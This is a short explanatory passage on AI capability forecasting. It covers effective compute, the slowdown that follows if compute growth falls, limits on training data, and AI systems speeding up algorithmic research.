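Capability depends on how well developers use compute as well as how much they have. A common simplification is

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If a laboratory's physical compute grows 4× a year and algorithms improve 3×, effective compute grows 12×. If physical growth falls to 2×, effective compute grows 6×, and a hundredfold increase takes 31 months instead of 22. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so this drop would slow progress by about 28%.

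That is probably too optimistic over a longer period, since researchers use compute to test new algorithms. If algorithmic progress also slowed to half its pace, about 1.7× a year, overall progress would be half as fast. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve even if companies stopped adding compute and staff. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, he wouldn't expect progress to be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

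More compute may also become less useful as good training data runs out. According to the essay's estimate, a model trained on the $140 billion system of 2028 would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens of text. Developers might have only about 100 trillion good tokens, so they would have to train on them 14 times. They could instead use the compute for video or reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at a task), but nobody knew in 2025 how far reinforcement learning would scale.

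AI could counter the slowdown in capability by doing more of the research itself. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. That share is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research, because experiments still have to wait for compute. But if AI systems find better algorithms with the same number of chips, capability could keep rising quickly for some time after growth in compute slows.
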